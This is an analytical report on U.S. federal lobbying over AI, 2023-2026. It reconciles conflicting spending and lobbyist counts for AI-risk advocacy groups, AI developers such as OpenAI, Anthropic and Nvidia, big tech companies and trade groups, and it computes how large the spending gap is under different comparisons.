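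Siviq, a site that compiles nonprofits' payments to contractors, lists $201,122 from the institute to Dentons in 2023 for "strategic and lobbying consulting". That is an upper limit on what the institute paid Dentons for lobbying that year, because some of the work may have been strategic advice, which the firm wouldn't have had to report under the LDA.

The Center for AI Policy's early records are the most scattered. Its later director, Jason Green-Lowe, registered under his own name in July 2023, and a colleague, Jakub Kraus, did the same in August. The center didn't register its own staff until November 20. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* also shows an outside firm that filed reports for the third and fourth quarters of 2023 and then ended its registration. The firm's client was probably the same organization under its longer name. The center filed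 no in-house report for the third quarter, so the income of Green-Lowe, Kraus and the firm counts in full. From the fourth quarter onward, the center's own reports should include what it paid them.

Legis1 puts the center's in-house spending at $483,720 from late 2023 through March 2025, including $77,591 for the first quarter of 2025. That leaves about $406,000 for the earlier period. A second Legis1 article gives $74,165 for the next quarter, but its running total is $531,720 since 2024. The two totals can't both be right. The smaller one is more believable, because the first article attaches $531,720 to one of the center's lobbyists, Katherine Forscey, and the second article probably misreports that sum as the center's own total.

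The AI Policy Network's in-house lobbying amount is known only through September 2025. Congress.wiki reports that the network paid Skyline Capitol $130,000 over the last three quarters of the year. Legis1's figure through September was $85,000, which leaves about $45,000 for the fourth quarter, so the network was still paying its outside firm at about the same rate when the year ended. These payments should not be added to the $264,000, but they suggest that the network's full-year total will be well above that amount.

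ARI's 2025 total is the most important figure here and the least certain. Legis1 reports that ARI had spent $2.81 million since April 2024. If ARI spent about as much in the other quarters of 2024 as the confirmed $230,000, it spent roughly $700,000 that year and $2.1 million in 2025. However, Legis1 may have added outside firms' fees to ARI's own expenses, as it did with the AI Policy Network. It lists $980,000 in fees to three firms: $600,000 to Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, $240,000 to Mindset Advocacy and $140,000 to Navigators Global. If the $2.81 million includes those fees, the correct total is $1.83 million, and the 2025 figure drops to about $1.1 million. ARI's four in-house reports for 2025 would show which figure is right.

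Usable totals for 2026 don't exist yet, because the AI Policy Network's amounts have to be looked up by client number and the third-quarter reports still have to be added for every group.

### Who lobbied for them

Lobbyists' names and former jobs are available for more of the groups than dollar amounts are. The figures below show the make-up of each team, but they come from different quarters, so they can't be added up to give a total for any one date.

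| Group and registrant | Period | Named lobbyists | Had worked or served in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Network, own staff | April–June 2026 | 7 | 7 |
| Future of Life Institute, outside firm | 2023–24 | 4 | 1 |
| Center for AI Policy, own staff | April–June 2025 | 3 | 2 |
| Control AI, Chamber Hill Strategies | January–March 2024 | 3 | 2 |
| ARI, own staff | July–September 2024 | 2 | 2 |
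| ARI, Neil Hill Global Strategies | From November 2025 | 2 | 2 |
| Encode, own staff | April–June 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| Alliance for Secure AI Action, own staff | October–December 2025 | 3 | 1 |
| American Security Fund, Allegiance Strategies | July–September 2025 | 1 | 0 |

Among the groups with more than two lobbyists, only the AI Policy Network had a team whose members had all worked in Congress. They had worked for both parties, while ARI's lobbyists disclosed congressional jobs largely with Democratic senators. Douglass Calidas, one of ARI's two in-house lobbyists in 2024, had been Amy Klobuchar's chief of staff and Joe Manchin's chief counsel. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* shows that ARI's outside team included Patrick Hayes, who had been Manchin's chief of staff. The other in-house lobbyist, Satya Thallam, had been chief economist of the Senate's homeland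 security committee and a senior counselor in the White House budget office.

Encode's lobbyists, Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, listed no former government posts. The Future of Life Institute's team had government experience, but little of it in Congress. According to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute*, Callie Fuselier had been a staff assistant to two senators, and Jordan Cooper had worked for the Secretary of Transportation. Patrick Kirby listed only internships and an externship at executive agencies. Treating every "covered position" as congressional experience would count three of the institute's four lobbyists as having worked in Congress, when only one had.

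Machine-written summaries can get these job histories wrong. In one, Legis1 reported that ARI's newest lobbyists, Jonathan Hale and Narda Jones, had never worked in Congress, and concluded that ARI had chosen technical expertise over connections. But the registration by Neil Hill Global Strategies lists both as former counsel to Senator Maria Cantwell and to the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the Senate's technology legislation.

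The table leaves out registrations that individuals filed under their own names, such as Green-Lowe's and Kraus's in 2023. Akash Wasil's own registration, for the British group Control AI, took effect in February 2024, a week before Chamber Hill's. The number of people also differs from the number of lobbyist–client pairs, because a lobbyist is counted once for each client. If client 70987 is the Alliance for Secure AI Action, three people (Chris Stewart, Clay White and Liam Anderson) lobby for both the Alliance and the AI Policy Network and account for six pairs. The two groups would then share more of their access to Congress than is apparent from their separate filings.

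### When groups arrived and left

The Future of Life Institute was the only one of these groups lobbying Congress before 2023. According to ProPublica, the institute's filings list bills from 2021 and 2022, mainly on spending and federal support for science and technology. The Center for AI Policy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the American Security Fund followed between July and September 2023, and Control AI and ARI followed in early 2024. No other group on the lists is known to have registered during the rest of that year.

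Five new groups registered in 2025, more than in 2023 or 2024. Encode's registration took effect on March 1, the AI Policy Network's on April 15, Palisade Research's on August 29 and the Alliance for Secure AI Action's on October 27. Control AI US's registrant number falls between the network's and Palisade's, and LDA.gov appears to assign these numbers roughly in order, so it probably registered between April and August. Control AI had already lobbied through outside registrants.

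Departures are harder to date. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* shows that Kraus terminated his registration, but the center continued to lobby with its own staff. The center is the only group that appears to have stopped lobbying altogether. In an appeal to donors, Green-Lowe warned that it would have to close within 30 days without new funding. The last amount it is known to have reported is for the second quarter of 2025. Legis1 took that quarter's filing as a sign of "sustained engagement", but a quarterly report reveals little about whether the filer can pay its staff the next quarter. A termination report would give the date the center stopped lobbying.

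### Whether 2025 was a rise

Total spending by the groups on the wide list almost certainly rose in 2025, largely because ARI's spending grew from about $700,000 to between $1.1 million and $2.1 million. Part of that increase is because ARI registered in March 2024 and so lobbied for less than ten months in 2024. But even the low estimate is an increase of more than half.

ARI accounted for roughly half of the known 2025 spending on the wide list, or nearly two thirds if the higher estimate of its spending is right. The known amounts for all the other groups add up to about $1.17 million, including $1.09 million from the core list. ARI's share will shrink as the missing reports come in, but on the higher estimate, those reports would have to add more than $900,000 to bring it below half.

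The core list is harder to judge. This comparison leaves out the Future of Life Institute because its 2024 amount is unknown. The other core groups' known spending was about $696,000 in 2024, counting the center's last weeks of 2023, and $726,000 in 2025. Those totals are close, but more of the known gaps are in 2025, including the AI Policy Network's fourth quarter and all spending by Control AI US and Palisade Research. If the network spent as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, the 2025 total would be about $850,000 before counting the other two groups.

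The increase came from newcomers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's spending grew by about 15 percent, from $270,000 to $310,000, while the Center for AI Policy's known spending fell by more than half as it ran out of money. Their combined spending fell from about $676,000 to $462,000. Spending by the AI Policy Network, a new group, more than made up for that drop.

Further growth seems likely in 2026. BG Advocacy, a Los Angeles firm, registered in February to lobby for the Future of Life Institute, which also retains Dentons. The AI Policy Network and Control AI US each added a lobbyist in the first half of the year. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* had already announced plans to expand the group's American work significantly. New hires usually cost money, but these registrations don't show how much, and BG Advocacy could have taken over some of Dentons' work.

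## What AI companies and trade groups reported

Companies' total lobbying spending is fairly easy to find, because journalists tally the largest amounts within a day or two of each filing deadline. The amount spent on AI is much harder to work out, because most of these companies lobby on many subjects and each quarterly report gives one sum for all of them.

### AI developers and Nvidia

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia had no federal lobbyists in 2022, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns for political reform. All three now spend more than $1 million a quarter on lobbying. The totals below are in-house expenses, which should already include fees to outside firms.

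| Company | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About $0.7 million | $4.9 million | $2.6 million |
| Anthropic | $0.72 million | $3.13 million | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | $1.76 million | $2.99 million | $2.22 million |

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, gives Nvidia's 2025 lobbying total and describes it as seven times the 2024 figure. OpenAI's totals for those two years are less certain because they are sums of quarterly amounts from Ithildin, a site that compiles public records about companies, and still need to be checked against the filings. Ithildin's amounts are the same as or close to those in other reports for the same periods. Fortune also gives $560,000 for the first quarter of 2025. For the first half of 2024, *AI Lobby Expands*, an earlier DeepLearning.AI article, gives $800,000, while Ithildin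 gives $820,000, which includes an amended report.

Anthropic's lobbying spending grew the fastest of the three once it had its own lobbyists. It expected to spend $500,000 in 2024 but spent about $720,000, and more than four times that in 2025. By mid-2026 it had passed its 2025 total. OpenAI's first-half spending rose from $1.18 million in 2025 to $2.22 million in 2026.

Nvidia's big increase came a year earlier. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reported that Nvidia spent $1.3 million in the first quarter of 2026, 37 percent more than a year before. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) described the company's spending as steady. Both descriptions are fair, because Nvidia spent less than usual in the first quarter of 2025 and averaged about $1.2 million a quarter that year.

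Smaller developers have started to file lobbying reports too. Reflection AI (2026), a New York company, reported $290,000 in lobbying expenses for the second quarter of 2026, its first quarter as a registrant. Its only listed lobbyist, Rachel Appleton, probably came from Anthropic, whose first in-house lobbyist had the same name and was still listed on its report for the end of 2025.

Some startups lobby mainly to find customers. Oprysko (2026) reported in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* that Coretsu, which sells AI tools to government, paid five lobbying firms $610,000 in the first quarter of 2026. Only Microsoft paid outside firms more for AI-related lobbying. Coretsu's founder said the company was in Washington because members of Congress and their staff want to make it "smarter, faster, and more efficient", which sounds more like marketing than a position on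 AI regulation.

The table omits the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI companies, because the available figures cover only its payments to outside lobbying firms. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that it paid them $1 million in 2025, up more than 220 percent from 2024, which implies roughly $300,000 in 2024. Any expenses on Andreessen Horowitz's own reports should be larger and would replace these amounts. A search for those reports should include "a16z", the name one of its lobbying firms uses for it.

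### The largest technology companies

Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million on lobbying in 2023, as Henshall (2024) reported in TIME. Three of the four still spent more than that in 2025.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $19.0 million, January to September |
| Amazon | $17.89 million | $4.4 million, January to March |
| Alphabet, including Google | $13.10 million | $9.4 million, January to June |
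| Microsoft | $9.36 million | $5.1 million to $5.6 million, January to June |

Meta spent more on lobbying in 2025 than any other company. It was still the biggest spender among technology companies in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). But its spending is no longer growing; it averaged about $6.3 million a quarter in the first nine months of 2026, slightly less than in 2025.

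Published figures for Google's lobbying spending vary widely. For the second quarter of 2026, Axios reported $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One reported $5.3 million for its parent company, Alphabet. The first-quarter figures were $2.9 million from Axios and $4.13 million from Fortune. Fortune noted that Alphabet files through several subsidiaries, and the lower figures probably leave some of them out. Issue One probably did not add outside firms' fees, because its figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia match those companies' in-house totals. Comparisons between quarters are consistent only if they use either Google or Alphabet throughout. From the first quarter to the second, the lower figures rose 23 percent and the higher ones 28 percent, but switching between them would show either a fall of 14 percent or a rise of 83 percent.

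The range for Microsoft reflects a similar but smaller disagreement. The figures from Oprysko and Axios for the first two quarters add up to about $5.1 million, and Issue One's add up to $5.6 million. Issue One may have included a subsidiary that the others missed.

Industry totals depend on which companies each source counts. Sludge (2026), an investigative news outlet, put the 2025 total for 11 large technology companies at more than $105 million. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure in its headline. Issue One counted $41.8 million for the first half of 2026, and included trade associations and social media companies such as Snap. The subtitle of its analysis assigns the whole sum to April through June, but the title's figure of $230,000 a day is correct only if the sum covers six months.

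### Trade groups

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business association, had 91 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, more than any other client, according to Public Citizen. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies, had 45, and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, had 42. Associations outside the technology industry also ranked high. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents electric utilities, had 38, the drug industry's PhRMA had 30, and the American Hospital Association had 28.

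The largest associations' dollar totals would be of little use for measuring their AI lobbying. The Chamber's *Lobbying Report* for the first quarter of 2026 lists subjects including overdraft fees, drone flights, satellite licensing and visas for seasonal workers. The print version omits the amount, and even the full record (number 38756-12) would not show what share of the money went to AI.

Smaller technology associations reported spending that moved in different directions. TechNet spent $370,000 in the first quarter of 2026, down from $570,000 a year earlier, and NetChoice spent $60,000, down from $110,000. In the second quarter, TechNet's spending rose to $440,000 and NetChoice's stayed the same. The Data Center Coalition more than tripled its first-quarter spending, from $123,000 in 2025 to $420,000 in 2026, according to Axios. Its members include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own totals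 should already include the part of their dues that pays for lobbying.

The AI Infrastructure Coalition, a newer association announced in November 2025, may add to these figures. It includes Meta, Microsoft, Google, Andreessen Horowitz and ExxonMobil. Public Citizen had found no lobbying filings from it by February 2026.

Some trade groups that lobby on AI oppose the developers. The Recording Industry Association of America, which paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, wants Congress and the White House to keep copyright protections that AI companies would find costly. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did, according to Bloomberg Government. A total for "industry lobbying on AI" that includes these groups combines spending from opposing sides.

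### What the money paid for

Axios' summaries of the 2026 filings show that this lobbying covered many subjects besides AI. Meta lobbied on children's online safety, data privacy, encryption and energy infrastructure. Microsoft's subjects included tax, digital trade and software patents. OpenAI's list was shorter but included copyright and cloud computing.

Anthropic's filings are almost entirely about AI, but they cover much more than safety. Its *Lobbying Report* for the fourth quarter of 2025 names two bills, the SPEED Act, which concerns permits for construction projects, and the GAIN AI Act, which concerns exports of advanced chips. The report also lists copyright, education, the economic effects of AI, research funding, and AI safety and governance. The company entered the same text and the same five lobbyists under two issue codes, so the report doesn't show which subject took most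 of their time.

Anthropic's lobbying spending rose in 2026 while the company was in a dispute with the Trump administration. The Pentagon objected to the limits Anthropic placed on military use of its models, and the company's first-quarter filing listed "acceptable use policy", defense procurement and supply chain risk. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on its models. Anthropic would have had good reason to spend more on lobbying in those months even if Congress had not been considering any AI safety bill, so the whole increase should not be counted as lobbying on AI regulation.

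The totals also combine companies that disagree on policy. The Washington Examiner reported that OpenAI and Google supported the 2025 proposal to block state AI laws, while Anthropic opposed it.

### Why one watchdog's totals are higher

The Project On Government Oversight, a nonprofit that investigates the federal government, published the most recent combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reported that the three companies spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 22 percent from the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million.

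The companies' in-house reports add up to $4.42 million, about $1.7 million less. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) lists $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI.

POGO probably added the outside firms' fees to the in-house totals. Oprysko found that in the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000 and OpenAI paid them $330,000. Each amount was just under a third of the company's in-house total. If the proportion was the same for all three companies in the second quarter, their total with outside fees would be about $5.8 million. Anthropic hired three new firms in the first half of 2026, so its fees may well have risen between the two quarters, which would explain more of the difference.

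POGO's longer-term total is too high by a similar proportion. POGO counted about $37 million since the start of 2024, of which about $29.5 million came before the third quarter of 2026. In-house figures for those ten quarters total about $22.5 million, so POGO's figure is 31 percent higher. An occasional error, such as counting one company's amended report twice, probably would not produce such a consistent difference. Proving the explanation would require the outside firms' reports, especially those for Nvidia, because its fees in this estimate are a guess.

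If this explanation is right, the three companies actually spent about $5.4 million to $5.7 million in the third quarter of 2026. The 22 percent increase that POGO reported could still be roughly right if outside fees and in-house expenses grew at similar rates.

Ithildin openly makes the same mistake by adding the $1.94 million OpenAI paid three firms to the company's $5.01 million of in-house expenses through 2025, for a total of "~$6.95M". The Washington Examiner's total of just over $5.1 million for Anthropic since 2023 should likewise be about $4.1 million.

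### Counting lobbyists and clients

Because the dollar totals don't separate AI from other issues, researchers often count the lobbyists and clients that mention it. In the most detailed analysis, Public Citizen searched House lobbying filings from 2020 through 2025 for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centers and a few related terms, such as "large language model" and "facial recognition".

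| Year | Lobbyists | Share of all federal lobbyists | Clients | Lobbyist–client pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% | 315 | 1,669 |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% | 283 | 1,617 |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 304 | 1,672 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | 594 | 3,555 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | 821 | 4,792 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | 1,024 | 6,110 |

Public Citizen prefers to count lobbyist–client pairs because counting only lobbyists misses the extra work when a lobbyist takes on more clients. From 2022 to 2025, the number of lobbyists grew by 168 percent and the number of pairs by 265 percent. The average lobbyist in the count went from about 1.3 AI clients to 1.7.

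Most of the growth came from new clients. The number of clients more than tripled from 2022 to 2025, while the average number of lobbyists per client rose only from 5.5 to 6.0. The typical new client was therefore probably a company or association that had not mentioned AI before, and many already lobbied on other issues.

Public Citizen found that 82 percent of this lobbying was for companies or their trade groups. The figure is a share of lobbyist-client pairs, which Public Citizen calls "lobbyists" in that part of its analysis. Corporate clients accounted for 5,016 pairs and all other clients for 1,094. The share of people lobbying on AI who worked for companies may differ from 82 percent, because one lobbyist can have clients of both kinds. The other 18 percent of pairs includes unions and universities as well as advocacy groups, so the catastrophic-risk groups' share is less than 18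 percent.

Microsoft ranked next after the Chamber, with 63 lobbyists, followed by Meta with 55, Intuit with 51 and Amazon with 48. Intuit, best known for tax software, had more lobbyists than Google, which had 45. Public Citizen listed 31 clients, each with at least 28 lobbyists, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them. The ranking favors organizations with large general lobbying teams, because Public Citizen counts a lobbyist who mentioned AI once in the year the same as one who worked only on AI.

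Counts of all of a company's lobbyists are larger. Issue One found that Alphabet paid 111 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026 and Meta paid 86. The six companies it examined, which also included Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, had 324 in total, up from 307 in the first quarter. Thirty-one lobbyists at outside firms worked for two or more of the six. These counts aren't limited to AI lobbying, so they can't replace or update Public Citizen's.

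Most of the clients were outside the technology industry. Software and services companies accounted for 1,448 of the 6,110 pairs, or about 24 percent. Public Citizen gives their share of the total as 30 percent, which is close to their share of the corporate pairs alone. Financial companies accounted for 382 pairs, including 42 for Andreessen Horowitz, and 57 companies in the broader defense industry accounted for 259.

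### Why OpenSecrets found fewer organizations

Public Citizen counted 1,024 clients that lobbied on AI in 2025. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, counted 774 organizations. The main known difference in their methods is that OpenSecrets searched only for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", while Public Citizen also included autonomous vehicles and data centers. Only Public Citizen's count would include a utility that lobbied on power for data centers without mentioning AI.

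The extra terms probably explain less than half of the gap. About 90 percent of the lobbyists Public Citizen counted for 2025 had filings that mentioned AI by name. If the same was true of clients, removing the others would leave about 920, still well above 774. The share could be lower for clients, since an organization that mentions only data centers may have few lobbyists. Public Citizen also merged some subsidiaries with their parents, such as Waymo with Google, which reduces its count and makes the gap harder to explain.

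Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. An early count misses late filings, and OpenSecrets has changed its figures for past years. Henshall reported 451 organizations for 2023, while ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* later gave OpenSecrets' figure as 460. ABC News also gave 462 for 2024 and described it as slight growth. But that count apparently didn't cover the full year, and Public Citizen found a 38 percent rise, from 594 clients to 821.

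Public Citizen's count was about 29 percent higher than OpenSecrets' in 2023 and 32 percent higher in 2025, which suggests a lasting difference in method. Either source can support a trend, and each shows growth of about 70 percent over the two years. A trend that starts with one source and ends with the other will be wrong. Going from OpenSecrets' 460 in 2023 to Public Citizen's 1,024 in 2025, for example, would show growth of 123 percent.

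### Lobbying firms' revenue from AI

Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. Its figures for earlier years imply that firms earned about $170 million in 2023 and 2024 combined.

Bloomberg Government calculated these totals by searching firms' reports for about 30 keywords and adding up the full income on each matching report. If a firm reported earning $50,000 from a client for work on taxes, trade and AI, the full $50,000 would count toward the total. Bloomberg Government acknowledges that such amounts "may not be fully attributable" to AI.

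Counting everything these clients pay as AI money can overstate spending on AI lobbying, which is easiest to see at small firms. Jeffries Strategies had four clients in 2025: Google, Amazon, Meta and Uber. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) attributed all of the firm's revenue to clients in AI or with AI priorities. The firm's head used to work on antitrust for the House Judiciary Committee and for Google, and some of what his clients paid may well have been for antitrust advice.

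The total also leaves out in-house reports, so it includes what Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI paid outside firms but not their staff costs. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft paid outside firms $772,000 of its nearly $2.4 million in lobbying spending. The $130 million is too high as an estimate of what outside firms earned for AI work, and it can't serve as an estimate of what the industry spent.

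Bloomberg Government's later figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. In June 2026, Oprysko reported that firms had earned more than $53 million from AI-related work in the first quarter, 36 percent more than a year earlier. That would put the first quarter of 2025 at about $39 million, but in the earlier analysis the highest quarter of 2025 was the fourth, at $37.2 million. The later analysis must have used wider criteria or revised data. Comparing $53 million with $37.2 million would suggest growth of more than 40 percent in one quarter, but some of that would come only from the change in criteria or data.

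### Where keyword searches go wrong

A keyword search can overcount AI lobbyists. The copyright section of the Chamber's report for early 2026 lists 16 items, including drug prices, counterfeit goods, patent fees and the appointment of the Register of Copyrights. One is "potential legislation related to artificial intelligence and intellectual property rights". The section names ten lobbyists, and a search for AI would count all ten. More careful searching can't fix this, because the form links lobbyists to an issue code, not to individual items under it.

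Some keywords also bring in lobbying that has little to do with AI. Bloomberg Government's list includes "smart glasses", "internet of things" and "augmented reality". Public Citizen's includes autonomous vehicles, which Congress was debating years before ChatGPT. Either list could suit a study of technology lobbying, but someone studying the regulation of advanced AI would want to remove these terms and report how much the total changed.

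Relabeling is a harder problem because it affects the trend. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg Government that anyone already lobbying on technology policy has "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist. A lobbyist who worked on data privacy in 2022 and on data privacy in AI models in 2025 would appear as a new AI lobbyist while doing nearly the same job. Some of the growth since 2022 must come from relabeling, though no one has measured how much.

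Keyword searches also miss relevant lobbying. Public Citizen gives the example of companies that write "energy infrastructure" when they probably mean data centers. Nvidia's lobbying firm, Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, described some of its work as "related to international trade in the semiconductor industry". Those words match none of Bloomberg Government's keywords, although sales of AI chips to China were among Nvidia's main concerns in Washington that year. A company that wanted faster permits for data centers could also list only the title of a bill, the SPEED Act, and a search for AI or data centers would miss that filing.

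A researcher can estimate both kinds of error by reading a sample of reports. To estimate overcounting, the researcher can sample the matching reports and count how many items in each section concern AI. Undercounting can be estimated from a sample of non-matching reports by known AI companies and chipmakers. The results would still describe only what filers chose to write, but they would show whether most of the 3,570 lobbyists counted worked on AI or whether many were included only because a colleague's AI work was listed under the same issue code.

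## How large the gap is under different comparisons

Companies outspent the catastrophic-risk groups in 2025 in every comparison below that counts Anthropic as a company. The ratio can be as low as 1.5 to 1 or well above 100 to 1, depending on which companies and groups are included, so it means little unless those are specified.

### Lobbying money in 2025

The core list's known lobbying expenses for 2025 total $1.09 million. The wide list's total is either $2.27 million or $3.27 million, depending on which estimate for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is right. The table shows three corporate figures divided by each of these totals, with all dollar amounts in millions.

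| Corporate figure for 2025 | Core list | Wide list, low ARI estimate | Wide list, high ARI estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 6.12 ÷ 1.09 = 5.6 | 6.12 ÷ 2.27 = 2.7 | 6.12 ÷ 3.27 = 1.9 |
| Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, all issues | 66.64 ÷ 1.09 = 61 | 66.64 ÷ 2.27 = 29 | 66.64 ÷ 3.27 = 20 |
| Lobbying firms' AI-related revenue | 130 ÷ 1.09 = 119 | 130 ÷ 2.27 = 57 | 130 ÷ 3.27 = 40 |

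The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic is the fairest of the three because AI is the main business of both companies. It understates the gap with the whole industry because it leaves out Google, Meta, Microsoft and every trade group. Adding Nvidia's $4.9 million alone would raise the core ratio from 5.6 to about 10. But OpenAI and Anthropic also spent some of their money lobbying on copyright, cloud computing and government contracts, which raises the ratio.

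The four large companies' totals show the size of the Washington operations that the risk groups face, but they are far too high as a measure of AI lobbying. Meta's filings for the last quarter of 2025 covered children's online safety as well as AI regulation and chip exports, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Still, the gap would close only if AI were a very small part of the companies' lobbying. Their AI spending would equal the core list's total if it were 1.6 percent of their lobbying spending, and the high estimate for the wide list if it were 4.9 percent.

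The ratio depends more on which companies are counted than on which source is used. Raw Story reported Issue One's higher 2025 figures for Alphabet ($16.62 million) and Microsoft ($10.1 million), which would raise the core ratio from 61 to 65. Sludge's total of $105 million for 11 companies would raise it to 96. Issue One's combined total of $71 million covers a different set of eight companies, which includes TikTok's parent and leaves out Amazon.

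The comparison with lobbying firms' revenue is the weakest. Bloomberg Government's $130 million total excludes what companies spend on their own staff, while the risk groups' totals include such costs. Bloomberg's total also includes money from other nonprofits, such as the Center for Humane Technology, and probably from the risk groups themselves. A consistent comparison would use only what the groups paid outside firms, which for the core list is about $600,000: $360,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $130,000 from the AI Policy Network and $110,000 from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The $130 million is about 217 times that amount, so the core list accounted for less than half of one percent of the firms' AI-related revenue.

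All these ratios are somewhat too high because the risk groups' totals are incomplete. Suppose the AI Policy Network spent as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, and Control AI US and Palisade Research spent $150,000 each, which is a guess. The core total would then be about $1.5 million, and the ratio for OpenAI and Anthropic would fall from 5.6 to 4.1. Completing the wide list's total the same way, with another $290,000 for its three smaller groups, would raise its high estimate to about $4 million and lower the ratio to 1.5.

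Realistically estimating the industry's spending requires guessing how much of the large companies' lobbying concerned AI. If a tenth to a half of it did, the four companies spent $6.7 million to $33.3 million lobbying on AI. With OpenAI and Anthropic, the total is $12.8 million to $39.4 million. Including the ranges for the missing reports and for ARI, that is roughly 8 to 36 times the core list's spending and 3 to 17 times the wide list's. Adding Nvidia and the trade groups would raise these ratios.

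The gap has probably widened since. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million in the second quarter of 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. The risk groups would have had to double their own spending to keep up.

### Named lobbyists

Public Citizen's count of lobbyists avoids part of the problem with all-issue totals because it includes only those whose filings mentioned AI or a related subject. Public Citizen found 55 such Meta lobbyists in 2025, while Issue One's estimate that Meta had one lobbyist for every six members of Congress implies about 90 in total.

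Counting the risk groups' lobbyists requires combining several filings. On the core list, the AI Policy Network had six lobbyists in early 2026 and the Center for AI Policy had three in mid-2025. Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* lists four at Dentons, the institute's law firm, which brings the total to 13 lobbyist–client pairs. Three people appear on both the network's reports and those of its outside firm, but each is counted once because the client is the same. The wide list adds four for ARI, three for the Alliance for Secure AI Action, two for Encode and one for the American Security Fund, for a total of 23.

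| Corporate pairs in 2025 | Core list, 13 pairs | Wide list, 23 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, at most 54 | 54 ÷ 13 = 4.2 at most | 54 ÷ 23 = 2.3 at most |
| Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google, 211 | 211 ÷ 13 = 16 | 211 ÷ 23 = 9 |
| All corporate clients, 5,016 | 5,016 ÷ 13 = 386 | 5,016 ÷ 23 = 218 |

OpenAI and Anthropic had at most 27 lobbyists each, because neither was among the clients with 28 or more.

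The four large companies' lead over the core list is much smaller in people (16 to 1) than in money (61 to 1), partly because the money covers every issue the companies lobby on. But counting pairs also favors the companies, whose lobbyists may have mentioned AI only once in the year.

The risk groups' counts also omit the lobbyists of three core groups and most of ARI's outside firms, and some of the lists date from before or after 2025. If the true numbers were twice these counts, the four companies' lead would be about 8 to 1 over the core list and 5 to 1 over the wide list.

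### What changes with ARI

ARI accounts for nearly all the difference in dollars between the two lists. Without it, the wide list's known spending is $1.17 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic outspend the list by 5.2 to 1, close to the 5.6 to 1 for the core list. Including ARI cuts that ratio to between 1.9 and 2.7 to 1. ARI has less effect on the number of lobbyists. The large companies have 9 times as many as the wide list, or 11 times as many without ARI's four known lobbyists.

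Whether to use the wide list or the core list depends on what the ratio is meant to measure. ARI has campaigned for testing the most advanced models, so an estimate of how much lobbying favored that kind of rule should include its spending. An estimate of how much Congress heard about extinction should leave ARI out, because its known filings don't mention it. Using only the wide list would make the risk groups look two or three times as large as they do on the core list, mainly because it includes ARI, whose filings refer to "responsible governance".

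### Where Anthropic belongs

Anthropic is the harder case because where it is counted can change which side spent more. The table compares the risk groups' spending with OpenAI's, first counting Anthropic with OpenAI, then leaving it out, then counting it with the risk groups. A ratio below 1 means the risk groups' side spent more.

| Anthropic counted as | Core list | Wide list |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 6.12 ÷ 1.09 = 5.6 | 1.9 to 2.7 |
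| Neither | 2.99 ÷ 1.09 = 2.7 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| Risk advocate | 2.99 ÷ 4.22 = 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.6 |

If Anthropic were counted as a risk advocate, it would account for nearly three quarters of the core side's spending, and the four large companies' lead over that side would fall from 61 to 1 to about 16 to 1. Counting Anthropic this way can change which side spends more only in comparisons between the AI laboratories.

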